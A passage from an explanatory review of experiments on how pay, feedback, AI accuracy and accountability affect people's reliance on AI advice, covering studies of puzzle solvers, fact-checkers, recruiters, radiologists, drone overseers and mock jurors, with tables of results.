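|---|---|---|
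| Overrides of wrong advice | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Acceptance of right advice | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Correct answers without AI | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Correct answers when the AI was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Correct answers when the AI was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |

The first two rows cover only puzzles where the participant opened the chat. Overrides of wrong advice doubled while acceptance of right advice also rose, so the treated group became more discerning, not just more suspicious. At least some of the control group's over-reliance could therefore have been reduced.

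Shaw and Nave introduced pay and feedback together, so it isn't clear whether pay, feedback or both caused the change. In the checking rule, pay raises *v*, the value of catching an error. Feedback raises the error rate a person expects, because someone who copies the chatbot's answer and learns it was wrong has reason to check the next one, even without a bonus. Separating the two would take two more groups, one with pay alone and one with feedback alone.

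The treatment also did not reduce the harm from bad advice. Accuracy was 11.7 points lower with wrong AI advice than without AI in the control group, and 18.7 points lower in the treated group. The difference between the groups could be due to chance, since each participant solved only one puzzle without AI. Relative to each group's accuracy without AI, the drops were almost the same, at 28% for the control group and 29% for the treated group. Pay and feedback made people better at the puzzles both without AI and with wrong AI advice.

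The 64.2% roughly measures how well these people could do when they had reason to try. People with the same incentives reached only 45.5% when offered a wrong answer, so lack of ability at puzzles does not explain the remaining gap. They may have thought the chatbot reliable enough, or its explanation may have misled them. Checking may also not have been worth the effort, since if the chatbot was wrong about half the time, they would have earned at most 10 cents on average by checking, plus a better chance in the lottery.

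A much larger bonus had less effect in a more realistic task. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) paid raters by the hour to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini model were factually accurate. Some raters researched each sentence on their own, while others also saw material from an AI fact-checker. One version showed only search results and selected evidence, and another added the AI's reasoning and verdicts. The bonus experiment used 280 sentences on which the AI had low confidence, and the AI judged only 60.5% of them correctly. Raters who completed at least six ratings and got 80% of them right received a bonus equal to their hourly rate.

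The bonus made no significant difference to overall accuracy, which went from 67.3% to 68.9% among raters working alone and from 73.3% to 72.4% among those who saw search results and evidence. Raters who saw the AI's verdicts also did slightly worse with the bonus than without it.

On the sentences that the AI got wrong, the bonus raised the accuracy of people working alone from 61.4% to 67.1%. But raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still did much worse on these sentences than unaided raters offered the same bonus. Seeing the verdicts cut the odds of a correct rating by about half without a bonus and by about two-thirds with one. As with Shaw and Nave's puzzles, the incentive improved people's own work without reducing the loss from bad advice.

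The bonus made raters slower, which suggests that they tried harder. The incentive was also substantial. A rater who judges 25 sentences with a 70% chance of getting each one right has about a 19% chance of reaching the 80% target. Raising her accuracy to 75% doubles that chance to about 38%, which adds nearly a fifth of an hour's pay to her expected earnings. The raters' problem was probably that they didn't know how to gain those five points. Jain and colleagues had also already told everyone why the work mattered, asked them to put quality before quantity and warned them that the AI could be wrong, which may have reduced the bonus's additional effect.

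### What people believe about the AI

Paying people for accuracy gives them a reason to choose whichever answer they think is more likely to be right. If they think the AI's answer is more likely to be right, paying them more will not make them reject it.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested this with AI advice that was almost always wrong. They asked participants six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle, and participants could always decline to answer. In three of their experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. The others had no money at stake. The table gives the share of questions that participants declined to answer.

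| Experiment | No AI, no stakes | No AI, stakes | AI, no stakes | AI, stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes explained once (812 people) | 17% | 21% | 1% | 2% |
| Reminder on every question (843 people) | 32% | 41% | 2% | 8% |
| Reminder, and AI answer always shown (853 people) | 35% | 39% | 1% | 7% |

With regular reminders, the stakes raised the share of declined questions by about six percentage points when AI was available, but the share stayed far below that of people without AI. In the experiment with reminders and optional advice, the stakes also reduced the number of questions on which participants consulted the AI from 5.27 to 4.53 out of six, and raised their share of correct answers from 11% to 16%. People without AI in that experiment got 27% or 28% right, whatever the stakes.

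Under this payment rule, access to the AI cost participants money. Participants in that experiment with stakes and AI got 16% of the questions right, declined 8% and got 76% wrong, which works out to a loss of 36 cents each over six questions. Those with stakes but no AI would have lost about 3 cents each.

The participants did not know this. With these payoffs, a person should answer whenever she thinks she is more than 50% likely to be right. In the experiment that measured confidence, participants with money at stake rated theirs at 73.5 out of 100 on average with AI and 37.7 without it. An answer with a 73.5% chance of being right earns 4.7 cents on average, so someone that confident has no reason to say "I don't know". Higher stakes make mistakes more costly, but she thinks her answer is probably right.

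Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that AI changes people's willingness to use their own judgement but not their capacity to do so, because money partly restored their use of it. The results only partly support this. Even with reminders and stakes, people with optional AI advice declined to answer 8% of questions, compared with 41% for people without AI. Larger stakes might have closed that gap, as the researchers acknowledge, or participants may have been unable to tell plausible inventions from facts, in which case more money would not have helped.

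When an AI is better than the person at a task, paying for accuracy can rightly lead the person to rely on it more. In *Incentives, Framing, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (2026), Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues asked almost 1,500 people to estimate the nightly price of Airbnb apartments in Vienna. About two-thirds of the participants saw an algorithm's estimate after making their own and could revise theirs. Some participants received fixed pay, some were paid according to their own accuracy, and some competed in a tournament. Compared with fixed pay, both accuracy pay and tournaments led people to spend more time on the task and rely more on the algorithm.

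They measured reliance by how far people moved towards the advice. If someone first guesses $60, sees an estimate of $100 and settles on $80, she has moved halfway, a weight of 0.5. After the first apartment, performance pay raised the average weight by about 0.09 and tournaments raised it by 0.06 to 0.07. Participants had good reason to move further, because the best prediction of the true price put a weight of about 0.85 on the algorithm's estimate and less than 0.06 on the participant's own first guess. But the extra reliance was too small and uneven to clearly improve final accuracy.

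People spent little of the extra time scrutinizing the algorithm's advice. Among those who received it, performance pay added about six seconds per apartment to the time spent on the first estimate, which they made before seeing the advice, but less than one second to the time spent on the final estimate. They also gave their first estimate less weight when making the final one.

Older experiments had found the opposite. In 1986, Hal Arkes, Robyn Dawes and Caryn Christensen studied how people use a decision rule when outcomes are partly random, and in 1990 Robert Ashton studied accounting decisions. Greiner and colleagues write that financial incentives in this work seemed to lead people to waste effort when they would have done better to rely on the algorithm.

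One possible reason for the difference is that even the best rule makes visible mistakes when outcomes are partly random, so someone with money at stake may try to beat it even though she lacks the information to do so. In the Vienna experiment, by contrast, most participants knew little about the city and had advice from a model trained on more than 5,000 listings. Attitudes to algorithms may also have changed since 1990. No experiment has separated these explanations, but the two sets of results show that a person who cares more about being right may override the AI more or less often.

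### Paying people to decide for themselves

An employer who wants independent judgement could pay for it directly. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, worked out when such a payment should be necessary and then tested two versions of it. In their model, the AI is right with probability *a*, which is 1 − *p* for the case at hand, and the person is right with probability *h* if she solves the problem herself. A correct answer earns her γ, a wrong one costs her β, and solving the problem takes effort worth λ. She defers to the AI when

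*a* ≥ *h* − λ/(γ + β)

The last term is how much less accurate than her the AI can be while she still accepts its advice. Suppose a correct answer earns 6 pence, a wrong one costs nothing, and avoiding the effort of solving the problem is worth 1.2 pence to her. The margin is then 1.2/6, or 20 percentage points. If she would be right 75% of the time and the AI is right 60% of the time, solving the problem is worth 0.75 × 6 − 1.2 = 3.3 pence to her, and accepting the advice is worth 0.6 × 6 = 3.6 pence. She therefore accepts the advice, although she would be right more often on her own. Higher stakes narrow this margin but never remove it.

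A bonus θ for correct answers that she works out herself can remove it. The condition becomes

*a* ≥ *h* + (θ*h* − λ)/(γ + β)

and the last term disappears when θ = λ/*h*. In the example, that takes a bonus of 1.6 pence. If the bonus is any larger, she starts to reject advice that is better than her own judgement.

Holstein and colleagues tested this on 180 people from Prolific, in three groups of 60. Participants had five minutes to sort up to 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories. For each photograph, they saw the AI's label and its confidence, then chose whether to accept the label or classify the photograph themselves. People had done better than the AI on ten of the photographs, the AI had done better on another ten, and the two had done about equally well on the rest.

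| Group | Pay for a correct answer | Bonus for solving correctly | AI labels accepted without solving | Correct on photos where people beat the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 6p | None | 50.5% | 49.9% |
| Static bonus | 3p | 3p on every photo | 13.0% | 48.2% |
| Dynamic bonus | 3p | 6p when the AI's confidence was below 50% | 19.9% | 57.3% |

The static bonus cut acceptance by about three-quarters, but much of this drop came from participants copying the AI's label instead of accepting it. To earn the bonus, a participant had to press the "solve" button and give the correct answer. She had already seen the AI's label, so she could press "solve", pick the same label from the list and collect the extra money. On a photo where the AI was 87.5% likely to be right, accepting its label earned 2.6 pence on average, while copying it through the "solve" screen earned 5.25 pence.

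Many participants seem to have done this. People chose to solve a photo and then gave the AI's own label at a rate of 45.4% with the static bonus, compared with 17.3% in the baseline group. The baseline group had nothing to gain by copying, so its rate probably reflects honest agreement. Some of the increase could be honest too, since people who solve more photos will agree with the AI more often. But one participant admitted to choosing "solve" even when the AI was right "in order to receive the bonus".

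On the photos where the AI did better than people, the static bonus cut acceptance from 73.4% to 29.7%, yet accuracy rose slightly, from 81.4% to 84.1%. This is further evidence that participants weren't really replacing the AI's labels with their own weaker judgements, which should have lowered accuracy.

The dynamic bonus made copying less attractive because it applied only where the AI was probably wrong. If the AI's label has a 37.5% chance of being correct, copying it through the "solve" screen earns 3.4 pence on average. A participant with a 60% chance of labelling the photo correctly earns 5.4 pence on average, but has to put in the effort. There was no bonus where the AI was confident, so nobody gained by pretending to work on those photos. Participants accepted 45.2% of the AI's labels on photos without the bonus and 10.1% on photos with it. On photos that were easier for people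 than for the AI, acceptance fell from 22.1% in the baseline group to 13.1%. The rate of copying was still 31.8%.

Holstein and colleagues report that the dynamic bonus also significantly improved accuracy, from 64.3% to 65.3% overall and by about seven points on the photos where people beat the AI. The evidence for these gains is weaker than for the fall in acceptance, because even the seven-point gain is a quarter of a standard deviation, which an ordinary comparison of two groups of 60 could not distinguish from chance. People with the dynamic bonus also reported a higher mental load than the baseline group and finished fewer photos, averaging 23.6, compared with 25.4 in the baseline group and 26.9 with the static bonus.

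### Why the results differ

The size of the stakes explains little of the disagreement. Jain and colleagues offered to double people's hourly pay and saw almost no change in accuracy, while Shaw and Nave offered 20 cents and a lottery entry per correct answer and saw overrides of wrong advice double.

People's ability to detect errors explains more. Anyone who doubts the 10-cent answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle can test it by adding the price of a 10-cent ball to that of a $1.10 bat, which gives $1.20. Checking a factual claim means searching for sources and judging them, and a rater can spend longer on that without getting any closer to the truth. A bonus raises *v* in the checking rule, but this has little effect if *d*, the chance that a check catches an error, is low. This fits an earlier result that Jain and colleagues had expected to repeat. In 2023, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues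 found that higher bonuses reduced over-reliance among people solving mazes, where anyone can trace the AI's route and see whether it works.

Feedback probably matters too. Shaw and Nave's treated participants received feedback that could teach them that the chatbot often misled them. Participants in the film experiments received none and remained confident in answers that were mostly wrong.

The quality of the AI may explain why higher stakes lead people to rely on it more in some experiments and less in others. As stakes rise, the effort term in Holstein and colleagues' condition shrinks towards zero, and a person should accept the advice whenever she thinks the AI is more likely to be right than she is. People estimating prices in an unfamiliar city moved towards the advice of a good algorithm, while people given unreliable film advice consulted it less often when they had money at stake.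 Shaw and Nave's chatbot was right on some puzzles and wrong on others, and people got better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. These results fit the explanation, but the experiments differ in several ways at once and don't test it directly.

### From online bonuses to jobs

These experiments assigned pay at random, so they can show that pay changed behaviour. They are much weaker evidence of how strongly a claims reviewer or a doctor would respond to incentives at work.

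One reason is that the AI in most of these experiments was wrong far more often than a company would tolerate. None of them tested the economic models' prediction that paying people for accuracy becomes very expensive when errors are rare.

Participants also spent only minutes or hours on the task, too little time for habits to form or skills to fade. Practice alone can change the results. When Jain and colleagues later repeated their study, many of the raters had more experience, and unaided accuracy on the low-confidence sentences rose from 67.3% to 74.1%. The search results and evidence that had helped raters earlier no longer made a significant difference.

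The experimenters could pay for correct answers because they knew them. Employers often learn whether a decision was correct much later or not at all, and most professionals earn a salary that doesn't depend on each decision. Holstein and colleagues suggest that their bonuses would suit work such as medical diagnosis, legal review and content moderation, where organisations log individual decisions and can eventually see their outcomes. They expect the bonuses to be harder to use where pay is fixed, quality is subjective or outcomes take a long time to appear.

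Salaried reviewers have things at stake besides a bonus, including promotion, professional pride and the opinion of colleagues. A doctor who ignores a 10-cent bonus might work very hard to avoid harming a patient. Some workplace pressures also favour agreeing with the machine. A professional who overrides a recommendation may have to justify doing so to a manager or a court, whereas a Prolific participant who wrongly overrides a chatbot loses a few cents and never has to explain the decision.

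## Experiments that change the quality of the AI

Researchers can also keep pay the same and vary the AI by hiding its advice from some people, making it wrong more often, or showing people its confidence level. Under the checking rule, people should put in less effort when the advice is better, and in some experiments they do. But the size of the drop depends a lot on what the researchers compare, and people often lose more accuracy through other mistakes in using the advice than through reduced effort.

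### Recruiters with better and worse AI

The best-known experiment of this kind accompanied Dell'Acqua's model of recruiters who check only when they are unsure. Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters through a freelancing website at their usual hourly rates, which averaged about $40. Each read 44 applications for a software engineering job and decided whom to interview, judging only mathematical ability. The applications described real people who had taken a maths test in an international survey of adult skills, so Dell'Acqua knew which decisions were right. Recruiters earned a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

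Some recruiters had no AI. The others randomly received an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time or always, and their instructions told them how accurate it was. Recruiters judged 12 practice applications with feedback, then 32 more without feedback, which produced the results. They had to click to open each part of an application, so the website could record clicks as well as time. For each AI, the table shows the average for recruiters without AI plus that AI's estimated effect.

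| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Correct decisions by the AI alone | n/a | 75% | 85% | 100% |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Clicks per application | 8.1 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 8.1 |
| Recommendations followed | n/a | 53% | 74% | 85% |

Recruiters with the 85% AI spent 38% less time on each application than recruiters with the 75% AI. Dell'Acqua calls this "falling asleep at the wheel". But recruiters with the 85% AI spent only 1.4 seconds less than recruiters with no AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most of the gap between the two AI groups exists because recruiters with the 75% AI spent ten seconds longer than those with no AI. The model doesn't predict this extra time, because in the model a recruiter without AI already checks everyone. Perhaps a doubtful recommendation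 gave recruiters more to think about. They opened few extra parts of the application, so they seem to have spent the time thinking rather than gathering information.

The evidence for the experiment's best-known claim, that better AI led to worse decisions, is thin. The one-point difference in correct decisions between the 75% and 85% groups is well within what chance would produce (p-value = 0.52). Dell'Acqua also combined recruiters' decisions with their stated confidence in a ten-point accuracy score. The 75% group scored 7.4 and the 85% group 7.2, a gap that chance alone would produce about one time in 20.

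The 85% group got slightly more decisions right than the group without AI, but popular accounts have overstated the findings. Ethan Mollick writes in *Co-Intelligence* that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI or none, in a passage quoted in *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024).

Collins also compares the recruiters with the AI working alone, which the headline result leaves out. Alone, the 85% AI would have been right about ten percentage points more often than the recruiters using it, and the perfect AI 15 points more often. Recruiters with the 75% AI roughly matched it. So the 85% group lost accuracy by overriding good advice, since following the AI blindly would have raised their score to 85%. A recruiter who is right 72% of the time on her own can improve on an 85% AI only if she can tell when it is wrong, and these recruiters mostly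 couldn't. Collins concludes that firms should take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one.

The perfect AI is the closest test of what people do when errors are very rare. Recruiters were told it was right in more than 99% of cases. If the bonus rose evenly with accuracy, each application was worth at most about 62 cents, so a check was worth less than one cent, while nineteen seconds of a $40-an-hour recruiter's time is worth about 21 cents. By the checking rule, these recruiters should have accepted every recommendation without checking. But they opened as much of each application as people without AI did, and overrode about 15% of the recommendations, even though every recommendation was right.

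They may not have believed the instructions, or they may have wanted to do a proper job for a client. They had also been hired for an hour, so they may have gained little by finishing early. An employer who saw only the 15% override rate could have mistaken it for a sign of good independent judgement.

Recruiters followed the 75%-accurate AI 53% of the time, a figure that is hard to interpret. A recruiter who ignored that AI and was right 72% of the time would still agree with it in about 61% of cases if the recruiter's errors were unrelated to the AI's. To agree with it only 53% of the time and still be right 75.4% of the time, recruiters would have had to override about 95% of its wrong recommendations. That is hard to believe of people who were right 72% of the time without help, so the measure may not be simple agreement about whom to interview.

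Dell'Acqua attributes the benefit of the weaker AI to its effect on experienced recruiters. Among the seven in ten who said they had considerable experience, the 75% AI raised accuracy by 3.1 points and the 85% AI by 1.0. Among the rest, the gains were 0.4 and 2.5 points. With the perfect AI, experienced recruiters gained 10.9 points and the others 16.8. This would make sense if experienced recruiters trust their own judgement more, which helps when the AI is often wrong and hurts when it is always right. But the less experienced group had only 49 people across four conditions, too few to establish the pattern.

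It is also unclear how long the effort gap would last. Recruiters with the 75% AI spent 12.5 seconds longer than those without AI in the first half of the main task, and 7.8 seconds longer in the second half. Their accuracy advantage stayed at about three points.

Collins points out that the instructions differed in more than the accuracy figure. They described the 85% AI as having performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", and the 75% AI as having performed "well" and made "some mistakes". Recruiters may have reacted to this wording rather than to the ten-point difference in accuracy. Collins doubts that the accuracy result would replicate but is more optimistic about the time result. The study is still a working paper, and nobody appears to have published a replication, although the HBS AI Institute at Harvard counts it among its foundational research.

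### Fact-checkers and the value of an AI estimate

A much larger experiment by Agarwal and colleagues measures how people respond to each level of AI confidence when judging whether statements are true. In July 2024, 1,501 people on Prolific each judged 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia, about two-thirds of which were true. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer and had a chance of winning $20 that rose with their accuracy. Beside each statement they saw a link to a Google search and an estimate, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o model, of the probability that the statement was true. The researchers had adjusted these estimates so that, for example, 80% of the statements given an 80% chance were true.

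Agarwal and colleagues define *V*(*x*) as the probability that a person classifies a statement correctly after seeing the AI's estimate, *x*. It measures the combined effect of how hard people look for information, what they find, and how well they weigh it against the AI's estimate. Someone who copies the AI will be right with probability *x* when *x* is above one half, and 1 − *x* when it is below. Comparing *V*(*x*) with that probability shows where people do better than they would by copying the AI.

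| AI's estimate that the statement is true | AI alone is right | People who see the estimate are right |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 50% | 50% | 62% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

People did better than the AI when its estimate was between 33% and 69%. Outside that range they would have done better to copy it.

The shape of *V*(*x*) also shows whether effort crowd-out is strong enough to make good advice harmful. If people who saw an estimate of 50% researched carefully enough to get 85% right, while people who saw 80% stopped researching and got only 80% right, an employer would do better to hide the AI's confident estimates. Agarwal and colleagues found no sign of this. Accuracy was lowest when the AI's estimate was near 50% and rose as the estimate moved towards 0% or 100%, so it was best to show people the full estimate for any statement they had to judge.

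If accuracy depends only on the probability people see, *V*(*x*) can predict the results of arrangements nobody has tried. The researchers tested this in September 2024 on 2,000 new participants, each of whom worked under five arrangements. In two of them, the AI decided the statements it was confident about and left the others to people.

| Arrangement | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
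| People decide everything without seeing AI estimates | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see the exact estimate | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three broad estimates | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest without estimates | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest with estimates | 75.1% | 74.9% |

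The AI alone was right 73.3% of the time. Showing people its estimates improved their accuracy by about 3.5 percentage points, but they still did no better than the AI. Dividing the statements between people and the AI worked best. Seeing the AI's estimates then made little difference, because people judged only the statements on which those estimates were little help.

### How much did lower effort cost?

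Agarwal and colleagues measured effort by how long people spent on a statement, whether they clicked the Google link, and whether they said they had used an outside source. People spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it certain to be true than when it rated it 50% likely to be true. The advice probably doesn't account for all of that difference, since the statements with confident estimates also seem to have been slightly easier for people who couldn't see the estimates.

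A fairer test compares people who saw the AI's estimates with people who didn't. Those who saw them spent 8% less time per statement (44.6 seconds rather than 48.3). They used an outside source for 63% of statements rather than 69%, and their rate of clicking the Google link was 37% rather than 42%. The time savings were largest when the AI was confident. People saved 7.0 seconds when it put the chance that a statement was true above 75%, 4.4 seconds when it put the chance below 25%, and only 1.0 second in between.

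To estimate how much the drop in effort worsened people's own information, the researchers first used the group without AI estimates to work out how the quality of that information varied with effort. They then calculated its quality at the lower effort levels of people who saw the estimates. The probability that a person's own information pointed to the right answer fell by only 0.1 percentage points overall, a change too small to distinguish from zero. It fell by 2.7 points for statements the AI rated as probably false, but there were few of these. People seem to have cut back mostly on effort that gave them little information.

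This calculation includes only effort that the three measures record. Someone who keeps the same web page open just as long but reads it less carefully, because she has already seen the AI's answer, counts as making the same effort. People may also spend longer on statements that are hard to verify, which would make effort look less useful than it is.

People were overconfident in their own information, and this reduced their accuracy more than their distrust of the AI did. Statements they called definitely false were true 29% of the time, and statements they called definitely true were false 16% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that accuracy would have risen by 1.7 points if people had given their own information its proper weight, but by only 0.1 if they had weighted the AI's estimate correctly.

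Overconfidence and effort are partly linked, though. People's certainty was least justified when they had used no outside source, and someone who already feels sure has little reason to consult one.

### What happens when the model improves

GPT-4o is now an old model, so Agarwal and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, on 5,000 of the statements to see how a better model would change the results. They combined its estimates with the *V*(*x*) they had measured in 2024. They did not run the experiment again with people, so the accuracy figures that involve human decisions are projections.

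| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol with web search |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's estimate | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Best division of statements between AI and people | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements left to people in that division | 45.5% | 13.9% |

The best division of statements between people and the AI is over two points more accurate than full automation with GPT-4o, but less than half a point more accurate with Sol. With Sol, people still get about one statement in seven, but mostly ones on which they are barely better than the AI. Giving them the final decision on every statement would now lower accuracy by more than three points.

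Sol is probably better than its score suggests. The researchers checked 20 of its apparent errors and found that the database's label was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of them. If the same proportion held for all its apparent errors, its real error rate would be closer to 5% than 14%, although 20 is a very small sample.

The projection assumes that people would respond to an estimate of, say, 95% from Sol as they did to the same estimate from GPT-4o. That may not hold when nearly every estimate is confident. People who rarely see an uncertain estimate might stop opening sources altogether, which would lower their accuracy, or they might learn to override the AI less, which would probably raise it.

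### Radiologists who read X-rays with AI

Professionals may respond differently from people on Prolific. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, an overlapping team (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) asked 227 radiologists to diagnose past patients from chest X-rays. The team varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's probabilities for various conditions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. The researchers judged each diagnosis against the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists, since many of these conditions have no definitive test.

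The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its probabilities moved their estimates about 18% closer to the AI's, but did not make them more accurate on average. Their accuracy improved when the AI gave a condition a very low probability, and fell when it gave an intermediate one.

It also made them slower. Average reading time rose by 4%, from about 154 to 160 seconds, even though most of the radiologists had a financial reason to let the AI save them time. Their companies paid them per case, so they earned more per hour by reading faster.

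Agarwal and colleagues also varied incentives in two of their three experimental designs. They offered some radiologists a chance to win a $120 gift card, with better odds if their estimates were close to the specialists'. The offer had no significant effect on accuracy, time or clicks. Radiologists with the offer seemed to move further towards the AI's estimates, as people pricing Vienna apartments did under performance pay, but the offer's effects, tested jointly, could have been due to chance.

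The radiologists mainly struggled to combine the AI's information with their own. They gave the AI's information about a quarter of the weight it deserved, and their own nearly full weight. Evidence from the AI that should have multiplied the odds of disease by ten multiplied them by only about 1.8. They also treated the AI's reading as independent of theirs, although both came from the same X-ray. For example, a radiologist who has noticed a faint shadow learns little from an AI estimate of 40% based on the same shadow. If she counts it as new evidence, she becomes too worried about the patient. This double counting would explain why uncertain advice did harm. A radiologist who looked harder at the X-ray could still make the same mistake.

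*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. At first, radiologists rejected 30% of the cases the AI flagged. By the second year they rejected 12%, while the speed of diagnosis stayed about the same. The radiologists may have learned when to trust the AI, or they may have become less willing to question it. The study used a staggered rollout rather than a randomised experiment.

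### How large is effort crowd-out?

In their fact-checking study, Agarwal and colleagues describe their 9% to 11% reductions in effort as smaller than the nearly 40% that Dell'Acqua found. But their figures compare people with AI advice to people without it, while Dell'Acqua's compares people with better and worse AI. Grouping the time results by type of comparison removes most of the disagreement.

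| People | Comparison | Change in time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 75% AI against no AI | +50% |
| Recruiters | 85% AI against no AI | −7% (could be chance) |
| Recruiters | Perfect AI against no AI | −7% (could be chance) |
| Fact-checkers | AI estimate shown against hidden | −8% |
| Radiologists | AI estimates shown against hidden | +4% |
| Recruiters | 85% AI against 75% AI | −38% |
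| Fact-checkers | AI certain against AI at 50% | −40% |

AI advice reduced the time people took by at most 8% compared with working alone, and in two cases they took longer. The two reductions of around 40% appear only in comparison with weak or uncertain advice. They aren't equivalent, because the recruiters' AI improved by ten percentage points, while the fact-checkers' AI went from chance to certainty, on statements that were also somewhat easier. The recruiters' response most needs explaining because the improvement was so small, and the different wording of their instructions is an obvious possible reason for it.

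One possible cause of the remaining differences is how much work the advice can replace. A fact-checker who trusts the AI can skip the whole search. The radiologists had to assess eight broad categories of disease, and the AI gave probabilities for only two of these and for some narrower conditions, so they had to study the X-ray anyway. Trusting the AI therefore saved them only a small part of the *c* in the checking rule.

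Training may matter too. Radiologists have a settled routine for reading an image and gave the AI little weight, so they had less reason to change how they worked. But the recruiters were also professionals, and their effort varied a lot, so expertise alone can't explain the pattern.

The form of the advice probably affects how much harm a given drop in effort does. Fact-checkers saw a separate estimate for each statement and could save their effort for the doubtful ones, which may be why working less reduced their accuracy so little. The recruiters' instructions gave a single accuracy figure for the whole set of applications. Someone who relaxes because an AI is right 85% of the time may relax just as much on the cases it gets wrong. No experiment has varied these features one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown.

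Time is also an imperfect measure of scrutiny, because it includes the time people spend reading the advice. If a radiologist spends ten seconds looking at the AI's probabilities and four seconds less on the X-ray, the software records that she worked six seconds longer.

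## Blame and legal liability as incentives

Most reviewers don't earn a bonus for each correct answer, but they can lose their reputation, their job or a lawsuit over a mistake. Judges have fined lawyers for citing cases that a chatbot invented, and umpires dread having a camera system reverse their calls in front of a crowd. In the checking rule, blame is part of *v*, the value to the reviewer of catching an error. Its effect depends on which errors people blame her for.

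Suppose an AI is wrong on 1% of insurance claims, and a reviewer can catch 80% of its errors by checking each claim, which takes effort she values at 50 cents per claim. If her manager blames her for every wrong payment, and she would give $100 to avoid each reprimand, a check is worth 0.01 × 0.8 × $100 = $0.80 to her, so she checks. Now suppose the manager excuses any mistake that the AI also made, and blames her only when she wrongly overrides the AI. She can then avoid all blame by approving everything the AI decides. Checking would take effort without reducing her blame, and may lead her to override the AI and be blamed if she is wrong.

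Most workplaces probably fall in between. If a wrong override brings more blame than a wrong approval, a reviewer needs stronger evidence before she overrides, like the judge in McLaughlin and Spiess's model who fears releasing someone against a recommendation to jail them.

### Accountability in simulated cockpits

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested the effect of accountability in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000). They used the simulated flight from Skitka's report to NASA, with its gauges, moving target and fallible aid. Students who knew they would have to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer of the events that the aid failed to announce, and followed fewer of its wrong instructions. Having to answer for tracking the target or responding quickly did not reduce these errors.

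This result fits the checking rule. Accountability for accuracy raises *v*, while accountability for tracking raises *c*, because looking at a gauge takes attention away from the target. The result also suggests that the students who were not held accountable could have caught more errors than they did.

By contrast, *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, varied what professional pilots of highly automated aircraft had to account for in simulated flights, and found no significant effect on their performance. Pilots already answer for their passengers' safety at work, so an experimenter's request may have added little. Pilots who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors. But the researchers noticed this only after the experiment, and careful pilots may be more likely to say they feel accountable.

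### Feeling responsible for a drone

If feeling responsible makes people check, software that weakens that feeling could make them check less. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) asked 274 people recruited online to oversee a simulated delivery drone. Each person watched ten short flight videos in which something went wrong, such as bad weather or a broken camera, and had seven seconds to choose a response or reject them all. The screen always listed six responses, but depending on the group, an AI left six, four, two or one available and greyed out the rest as unsafe. The correct response was available in every flight except the last, where every response led to a crash.

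Afterwards, participants rated on a seven-point scale how morally responsible they felt. Those with only one available response felt much less responsible than the others, and felt they had understood less and had less influence on the outcome. Whether the others had two, four or six responses made no significant difference. The participants who felt less responsible did not clearly hold the AI or its developer more responsible, since those ratings changed little.

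Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without weakening people's sense of responsibility, as long as a meaningful choice remains. However, accuracy improved only when the AI offered a single option. The one-option group had therefore caused fewer crashes before the last flight, which may be another reason they felt less responsible. They rejected the AI's suggestion in only 22 of 700 decisions, but the suggestion was nearly always right, so this doesn't show that they had stopped thinking about it.

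The experiment measured how people judged themselves, but not how much blame onlookers would assign to them or whether people who felt less responsible looked less carefully.

### How mock jurors judge doctors

In American malpractice cases, a jury may have to decide whether a doctor acted reasonably. Some legal scholars expected juries to punish doctors for following unusual advice from an AI. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this with an invented case about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or one five times as large. The doctor either followed the advice or gave the other dose, and the patient was harmed in every version. Each participant read one version and rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision.

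*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024. It added German participants, including doctors, because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. Higher ratings mean participants found the decision more reasonable.

| AI's advice and doctor's response | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German doctors |
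|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Unusual dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
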